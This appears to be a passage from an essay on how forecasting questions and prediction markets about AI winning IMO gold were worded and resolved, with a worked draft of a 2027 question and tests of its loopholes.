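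Traders had the same dispute under Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*. A model qualified if it was available, or described in detail in a public paper, before the contest. It could also attempt the problems after their release, if its performance was equivalent. Huang and Yang published their harness after the exam, and it was unclear under the rules whether a qualifying model still counted when run in a later harness. In the comments, one trader argued that the harness should disqualify the result but admitted having a stake in the outcome. The price of yes stood at 12%.

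Metaculus left its question about an open-source AI unresolved. The title already included "open-source" in October 2024, so nobody added the condition to avoid resolving the question on the 2025 results. The median forecast was July 2026 in October 2024 and 28 August 2026 in November 2025, after two closed systems had reached gold. Forecasters evidently didn't think the closed systems had brought an open-source one much closer.

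The Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* also stayed open. Its median forecast in November 2025 was 24 July 2026, around the time of the next IMO.

Other people ignored the distinction. A social media post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* shows the expected date of an AI gold moving from 2043, in July 2021, to a "final result" of 2025. Those forecasts probably came from the open-source question on Metaculus, which hadn't resolved.

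The verdicts in these cases differed mostly because the wordings covered different things. Christiano's terms concerned whether anybody had built a system that could win gold, while the others concerned whether outsiders could use or inspect one. The second kind of question would have been more informative for someone planning to use AI for mathematics in autumn 2025. The harness dispute, however, was caused by poor drafting, because two people could agree on every fact about Huang and Yang's result and still disagree about the verdict.

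### The million-dollar market and its dormant source

The largest market, on the real-money betting site Polymarket, had the worst wording. It asked whether "any AI gets a gold medal" in the IMO by the end of 2025. Accrue's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025* gives the volume as $1.0 million, and Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, counts 929 traders.

The market's description named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as its resolution sources. The market would resolve yes if either showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize.

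Most readers would have taken the opening words to mean a gold-level score, which two systems had reached by July 2025. But if a yes had to be based on the named sources, an AI had to win the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize.

Traders came to expect the stricter reading. In the final trades on Struct, a yes share cost 0.1 cents and a no share 99.9 cents. One trader paid $99.90 for 100 no shares to make a profit of at most ten cents, so they must have thought a yes was very unlikely.

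Neither source was likely to lead to a yes. The Grand Challenge was dormant, and its rules on Lean proofs and open release excluded both systems that reached gold level in 2025 anyway.

The AIMO Prize was active, but its design principles limit the grand prize to performance in a competition that it has approved. Entrants must also have followed its public sharing protocol by the time of the award. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave a 17% chance that somebody would win it that year.

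Naming two sources gave little protection, because both required developers to share their systems and the leading companies kept theirs closed. One source had also stopped operating. When nobody runs the named source, nobody can announce a success, so the market resolves "no" however well the AIs do.

In the market's defence, its description listed the sources. Before the exam, a trader on Manifold noticed that real-money markets gave about 30% when Manifold gave about 70%, and another guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source AI. If that was the reason, careful traders had already allowed for the wording. But in that case the price no longer showed the public how likely an AI was to reach gold, which appeared to be the subject of the title. A market titled "Will an AI win the IMO Grand Challenge?" could also have resolved to no, without misleading anyone.

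The 2026 edition kept both sources. Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* put the price of a yes share at 78 cents in April 2026 and warned of "open resolution ambiguity". Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* put it at 82 cents in June. In the earlier edition, which had nearly the same wording, a yes share was worth a tenth of a cent at the end of 2025.

The new market was small, with 99 traders and about $6,000 in volume, so its price is weak evidence of what people in general expected. The buyers may have hoped for a more generous ruling or an AIMO award, or they may not have read the description. A year earlier, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of somebody winning the AIMO grand prize in 2026 at 32%. At that probability, and with the Grand Challenge inactive, a yes share would be worth about 32 cents. The perfect scores that Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced in July 2026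 don't change this, since they came from neither the AIMO nor the Grand Challenge.

### The informatics question and other olympiads

Metaculus resolved qumeric's question about the informatics olympiad with the date 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the forecasters' median of 28 November. It most likely accepted o3's gold-level score on the 2024 contest as the qualifying result.

The resolution date suggests that Metaculus held the AI to the students' submission limit. Otherwise the question could have resolved about five months earlier, when o1-ioi reached a gold-level score with 10,000 submissions per problem. Or perhaps nobody raised that result with Metaculus. If the limit was the reason, the later date reflects a real difference between what the two systems achieved.

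Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* covered eight competitions and required only that an AI "win Gold" in each before the end of 2025. Its creator resolved the mathematics and informatics answers as yes, and planned to judge physics, chemistry and biology on the assumption that those exams were entirely on paper.

A trader pointed out that the physics olympiad gives 30 points for theory and 20 for experiments. A system that can't do the experiments can earn at most 60%, which the trader thought would make gold practically impossible. If only the theory papers counted, the market could resolve yes on a result that would not earn a student gold. The creator could have avoided this drafting fault by reading the competition's rules before opening the market.

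### The same results under each wording

The table shows how the main wordings would settle four sets of results, setting aside each question's closing date so that the 2026 results can be compared with the older ones.

| Wording | AlphaProof, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's terms for gold | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they kept to the human time limit and finished their systems before the exam |
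| Christiano's "hardest problem" | No | No | No | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Gold score under the human time limit, reported within a month | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the organisers' deadline matched the students' |
| The $500 bet's terms | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publicly accessible before the exam | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Open source | No | No | No | Unclear for Huawei; depends on Xiaohongshu's promised release |
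| Win shown by the Grand Challenge or AIMO | No | No | No | No, unless one of them confirms a win |

AlphaProof gets a no in every row, but with one more point it would have met the terms of a question that had no time limit and counted partial credit. Christiano followed the Grand Challenge in giving no partial credit, so under his terms AlphaProof would have needed a fifth complete solution even if it had been fast enough.

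Most of the uncertainty about 2026 comes from unpublished facts, such as how long the companies had. Christiano's terms would help here, because he was willing to ask the developers and to accept a defensible claim.

The open-source row also depends on when a system has to be open. Xiaohongshu's promise to release dots-note-3.0 came too late for the Grand Challenge, which required release before the exam. The AIMO Prize requires sharing only by the time of the award, so a later release could satisfy that part of its rules. Either release lets other people use the system, but only the earlier one shows that it existed before anyone saw the problems. If a question requires an "open-source AI" without giving a date, the adjudicator has to guess whether its writer wanted that evidence or only public access.

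## Writing the question: a worked draft

A clause in a milestone question can prevent one kind of wrong verdict and cause another. A false yes pays out on a contaminated or assisted result. A false no turns away a system that has the ability but fails some other condition, as the open-source rule would have done to both gold-level systems in 2025. If a clause prevents a false yes with probability p and causes a false no with probability q, it improves the question when

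p × (harm of a false yes) > q × (harm of a false no).

In an even bet the harms are equal, because somebody wrongly loses the same stake either way. The clause is therefore worth adding if p is larger than q.

The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, the market with the one-month reporting window, made a similar argument in defense of its rules. One critic had pointed out that developers could read the 2025 problems and then adjust their system to suit those problems. Another said that a company could try many versions of AlphaProof until one qualified by chance, and that the public would have to take the developer's word for what happened.

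The creator replied that a collection of versions is one system with many parts, and that running them all is legitimate unless people choose the adjustments after reading the problems or leave out the time that earlier versions used. The creator also wanted rules under which AlphaProof's 2024 result would have settled a question about silver if it had been fast enough. The creator knew of no check that would have stopped the cheats and still let such a result count, and so thought the rules balanced the two errors, accepting cheats and rejecting legitimate results, "about as well as possible".

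That was a fair defence for a question that had to include closed models. The cheats are much harder with an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) if the parameters must be available before the exam. A question about open-weight models can require this with little drawback, because it doesn't have to include closed models.

### Checking that the answer is still uncertain

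Suppose the question is whether an open-weight model released before the 2027 IMO will earn full marks there, within the human time limit and with IMO coordinators marking its work. Gold would be too low a threshold. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra models scored 30 at the 2026 contest, one point above the gold boundary, with official graders marking all its solutions. The system got full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6.

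Other results came closer to 42. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (*Humanize Olympiad Agents*, 2026) ran the open-weight Kimi K3 in a harness where one session writes a solution, a separate session reviews it and Lean checks the proof. The model solved all six problems in this setup. Xiaohongshu published weights for a preview of its dots3-note model on 14 August 2026, but DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) points out that the company's perfect score came from a branch of that model in a specially built harness.

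| System | 2026 result | Who checked it | Why it falls short of the new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, three versions together | 30 points | IMO graders, according to the team | It is 12 points below full marks |
| Branch of dots3-note | 42 points | The IMO, according to the company | The published files are not the ones that earned the score |
| Kimi K3 in Zhang and colleagues' harness | Six problems solved | Lean | The runs came after the contest, without coordinators |

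Suppose the best eligible system in 2027 has a 95% chance of full marks on each problem, independently. Its chance of a perfect score is then 0.95⁶, or 74%. At 90% per problem, it is 53%. If there is also a 60% chance that somebody enters an eligible system and its official score becomes public, the chance of a yes falls to 44% or 32%, respectively. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest the outcome is uncertain enough to be worth forecasting.

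Much of the doubt is about who will enter and whether the IMO will mark their work. Someone interested only in the mathematics could ask a second question that accepts Lean proofs from unofficial runs. The gap between the two forecasts would show how much the official conditions matter.

### A first draft

Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against a headline that claims more or less than the criteria, so the headline must include the main conditions: "Will IMO coordinators give 42 out of 42 in 2027 to an open-weight model released before the contest and working within the students' time limit?" Seven clauses follow, each with its reason.

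1. "The exam is the 2027 IMO, in the organisers' official text." Nobody has to search the training data for published solutions if the exam is newer than the model.
2. "Anyone can download the model's weights before the first paper begins, in local time at the contest site." A public download shows that the model existed before the contestants saw the problems.
3. "The system receives each day's three problems together and hands in its solutions within four and a half hours. It may use any number of machines." Organisers can time a submission, but they can't measure the computing power behind it.
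4. "The system hands in one solution per problem and chooses it without human help." Recognising a correct proof is part of the exam.
5. "While working, the system may run code and proof checkers. It may not use the internet or a collection of solutions, and nobody may add to its instructions. It scores zero on any problem where it breaks this rule." A ban on all tools would exclude systems like Xiaohongshu's, which used them to test and improve its drafts.
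6. "IMO coordinators mark the solutions by the scheme they use for students." AI markers can share a blind spot. Moshkov and colleagues had two sets of them estimate the Nemotron score, and both put it at about 32, two points too high, because they overrated the answers to problems 3 and 6.
7. "The score is public by October 31, 2027." The full account of the Nemotron entry came out in September 2026, about two months after the contest, so a one-month window could miss good evidence.

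### Five attempts to break it

A company could publish a preview in June, keep training it, and enter the improved version in July under the same name. Newspapers would report that an open model had scored 42, and clause 2 doesn't clearly exclude the entry. The Nemotron entry would raise the same problem, because it combined the general model with two specialists whose weights the team released with its report. Clause 2 needs an extra sentence: "Every set of weights that the system runs must be identical to files that anyone could download before the first paper, and the entrant must publish their hashes."

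In the next case, an open model writes 400 drafts, and a stronger closed model reads them and picks the correct one. The entry satisfies clause 4 because no person helped, but a mediocre model can win a medal this way if a good one checks its drafts. The fix is to add: "Every model that takes part, including one that only checks or chooses, must meet clause 2."

The rest of the harness must also exist beforehand. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which GLM 5.2's score on the 2026 problems rose from 20.7 points to 32.0 when the researchers replaced its developer's coding agent with their own harness. The draft should therefore require a hash of the harness to be published before the first exam paper. Requiring publication of the harness itself would help outsiders repeat the result, but it would exclude a company that gives away its model and sells the software around it.

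The Manifold critic's many versions are still possible if a company releases all of them. Suppose it publishes 40 variants in June, each with a 10% chance of a perfect score. If their results were independent, at least one would succeed with probability

1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.985.

Variants of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so the real figure would be lower, but the company would still gain from entering them all. A rule that requires only one public post can stop this: "Before the first paper, each organisation names one entry, and only that entry counts."

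In a fourth case, somebody steals the weights of a closed model and puts them on a file-sharing site in June. Anyone can then download them, as clause 2 requires, but few people would call this an open-weight release. The clause should say that the developer itself released the weights to anyone who accepts a standard licence, without approving users individually. That wording also excludes a model that only selected universities can download, but admits one whose licence forbids commercial use.

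Finally, the organisers might give AI entrants longer than the students. A company might then submit its solutions after nine hours and say they were ready after two. That could easily be true, since the Nemotron system had settled on all six of its submitted proofs within 100 minutes of the start of each session. But extra time can also improve a solution. When the team let the search continue, the system found a better solution to problem 6 after 8 hours and 25 minutes, and independent mathematicians gave it four points instead of one. The draft could say, "If the organisers allow more time, a solution counts only if a timestamped record shows that the system chose it within four and a half hours."

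### When the developer's word is the only evidence

The timestamped record comes from the company, so the criteria have to specify how far the adjudicator should trust it. An early version of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* accepts a "confident credible statement by its developers" that a system meets the conditions. One condition is that the system score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Outsiders can't count those exams, and a developer that trains on much of the web may not be able to either. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* can resolve to yes in three ways, whichever happens first. One is a developer's statement, so the question can resolve without anyone seeing a demonstration.

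Insisting on official confirmation has the opposite fault, because the IMO's silence about the 2026 scores would have ruled out even a true claim. The draft can ask for different evidence of different facts:

"The adjudicator accepts a statement from the IMO as proof of the score. Without one, the entrant's statement that coordinators awarded 42 is enough if the entrant has published all six solutions and the IMO has not disputed the claim by October 31, 2027. The entrant must publish a signed account of the time taken, the attempts made and any help received, and show the adjudicator the record of the run on request. If the entrant won't say whether it met a condition, the adjudicator treats the condition as unmet."

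Moshkov and colleagues' report would largely meet this standard, since it includes the submitted proofs, the code and the computing time for each problem. A dishonest company could still forge a record. The draft leaves that risk in place because removing it would mean rejecting every run that no outsider watched.

### Who decides, and by what standard

Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council for questions that might be among the most important 1% on its site. The council is one or more people named in the question's criteria, and Metaculus can replace a member who is unavailable. If a Manifold market's creator has disappeared and the market's meaning is unclear, Manifold cancels the market unless three moderators all agree on one reading. Moderators correct a blatantly wrong verdict but leave even a weakly defensible one alone, so a trader who dislikes a ruling has little protection beyond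 the question's wording.

Private bettors can name three people before the exam, none of whom has a stake in the bet or works for an entrant, and let any two of them decide. They should also name a substitute.

The criteria should give these people facts to check. Metaculus' checklist warns against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, because people under pressure may choose vague ones. The Manifold market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's prediction had this weakness. When Manifold withdrew the cash-prize version, its operator called the criteria "not really good enough" and promised to try to write a more robust version.

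Even careful criteria will sometimes give a result that seems silly. A commenter under *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says that Metaculus questions fairly often resolve against the obvious answer because of what most people consider "a mere technicality", and sees some value in stepping back from them. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Zvi prefers the technically correct answer when the text is well specified, unless that answer blatantly violates the question's intent. Zvi's rule is safer for bettors, because they can read the text but can't be sure what its author intended. The draft can still guide the adjudicator through gaps by stating its purpose: "This question is meant to show whether weights that anyone could download before the exam can produce six complete proofs in exam time. The adjudicator may use this sentence only where the clauses give no answer."

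### When the exam or its markers disappear

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the Metaculus question with the SAT condition. In late October 2025 it was still open, with about 1,700 forecasters and a closing date of 1 January 2200. Its early text settles disputes by a vote of the author and two AI experts of his choice, who won't be available by the closing date.

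It also relies on the standard of a contest that is no longer held. The system has to pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", an award for a chatbot that judges mistake for a person. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs the 2018 final, which had four judges and four 25-minute rounds. In each round, each judge questioned one bot and one human at the same time. A bot needed to fool half the judges to win silver. The 2019 contest had no judges, and the organisers stopped holding it after that.

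The words "of the type" allow an equivalent test to resolve the question, but somebody now has to organise one and persuade forecasters that it is equivalent. The test can also produce a false no, because a bot could fail by revealing knowledge that few people have, such as the exact population of Norway.

A question tied to the prize itself did worse. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened on 24 September and resolved as ambiguous on 27 October, after five people had made forecasts.

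If a source becomes defunct, Metaculus' administrators try to replace it with an equivalent unless the question forbids this. For the IMO draft, a replacement panel would be a mistake. If the IMO stopped marking AI work, mostly companies that expected a perfect score would pay a panel to mark theirs. The question could then resolve yes or be left without a verdict, but it would have no good route to a no, which is a fault that Metaculus warns about. Cancelling is fairer:

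"This question will be cancelled if the 2027 IMO has not taken place by December 31, 2027, if its problems become public before the first paper, or if nobody has reported by the deadline that coordinators marked any AI's work. A report that they marked a closed model's work is enough. If the exam moves, the deadline moves by the same number of days. If the question is not cancelled and there is no qualifying score of 42, the answer is no."

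Because of the cancellation clause, bettors can't read the price of a yes share as the chance of yes. Suppose the chances are 32% for yes, 48% for no and 20% for cancellation, and cancelling returns everyone's money. The fair price of a share that pays $1 on yes is then 0.32 / 0.80, or 40 cents.

### Changing the text after people have bet

Platforms differ on how freely a question's text may change. Metaculus strongly discourages edits once forecasting has begun, but its administrators may clarify a question early on, especially on points the text did not cover. After a question closes, they demand stronger evidence for complaints about an ambiguity that nobody had mentioned before. According to *How are markets clarified*, Polymarket adds rulings to a market's rules under the heading "Additional context", and those rules, not the title, decide the outcome. In *Guidance for running a market*,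 Manifold expects creators to clarify criteria that are vague or no longer work, and not to exploit loopholes in their own markets.

The Manifold market on gold medals at several olympiads shows how much clarifications can change a question. On 21 July 2025, a trader told the market's creator that some of the exams include experiments. The creator then decided that an AI could direct a human assistant in the laboratory, use robots, or run simulations if the olympiad's committee approved. Four days later, the creator added that a gold from the committee for theory alone would also count. Each change was a reasonable answer to a trader's question, but anyone who had bet on no because an AI can't handle laboratory equipment had lost the main reason for their bet.

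A stricter rule for the IMO draft would be: "Until the first paper begins, the author may add dated notes about cases that the text does not cover. No note may change the outcome of a case that the text does cover." Once the paper begins, the adjudicator has to decide from the clauses and the statement of purpose, because by then people know which reading would make them money.

### Adapting the draft to other exams

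Most of the clauses about dates, evidence and cancellation can stay the same for another exam. The ones in this table can't.

| Clause | Programming contest | Multiple-choice professional exam | Exam with a laboratory part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | The contest's hidden tests | The exam body's answer key | The jury, for theory and experiments |
| Attempts | The students' submission limit, with the same feedback | One answer sheet from one run | The students' time at the bench |
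| Tools | The system may run code | None | An assistant or robot follows the system's instructions |
| Threshold | A stated number of points | The pass mark for that sitting | The boundary for the combined total, or a stated theory score |

A question about a programming contest can more safely accept a test held after the event, because no human markers are needed, provided that the model was public beforehand and the contest's own tests score the programs. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with the 2026 informatics olympiad by sending Kimi K3's programs to the website Codeforces, which ran them against hidden tests. The programs scored 600 out of 600. The adjudicator would still have to check the time and the number of submissions.

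On a multiple-choice exam, guessing lets a model raise its best score by repeating the exam. Suppose there are 200 questions with four options each, and a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It will average 70%, but the best of 20 runs will typically reach about 74%, which could turn a fail into a pass. Short answers are also easy to memorise, and exam bodies may reuse questions. The SAT condition rightly called for comparing the system with that year's students and giving it images of the exam pages. However, it would be better to require an unpublished exam that the exam body wrote after the model's release than to limit the number of old exams in the training data.

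When an exam includes laboratory work, people may compare a theory score with a medal boundary set for the whole exam. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi K3 scored 30 out of 30 at the 2026 physics olympiad, with an AI marker applying the official scheme and people checking its marks. But those 30 marks cover only theory, which is 60% of the full exam. If a question counts theory alone, its headline should make that clear and its threshold should be a theory score. If the experiments count, the human assistant should carry out only the steps the AI specifies and report the raw readings. If a skilled physicist fixes a loose wire without being asked, some of the marks are due to the physicist rather than the AI.
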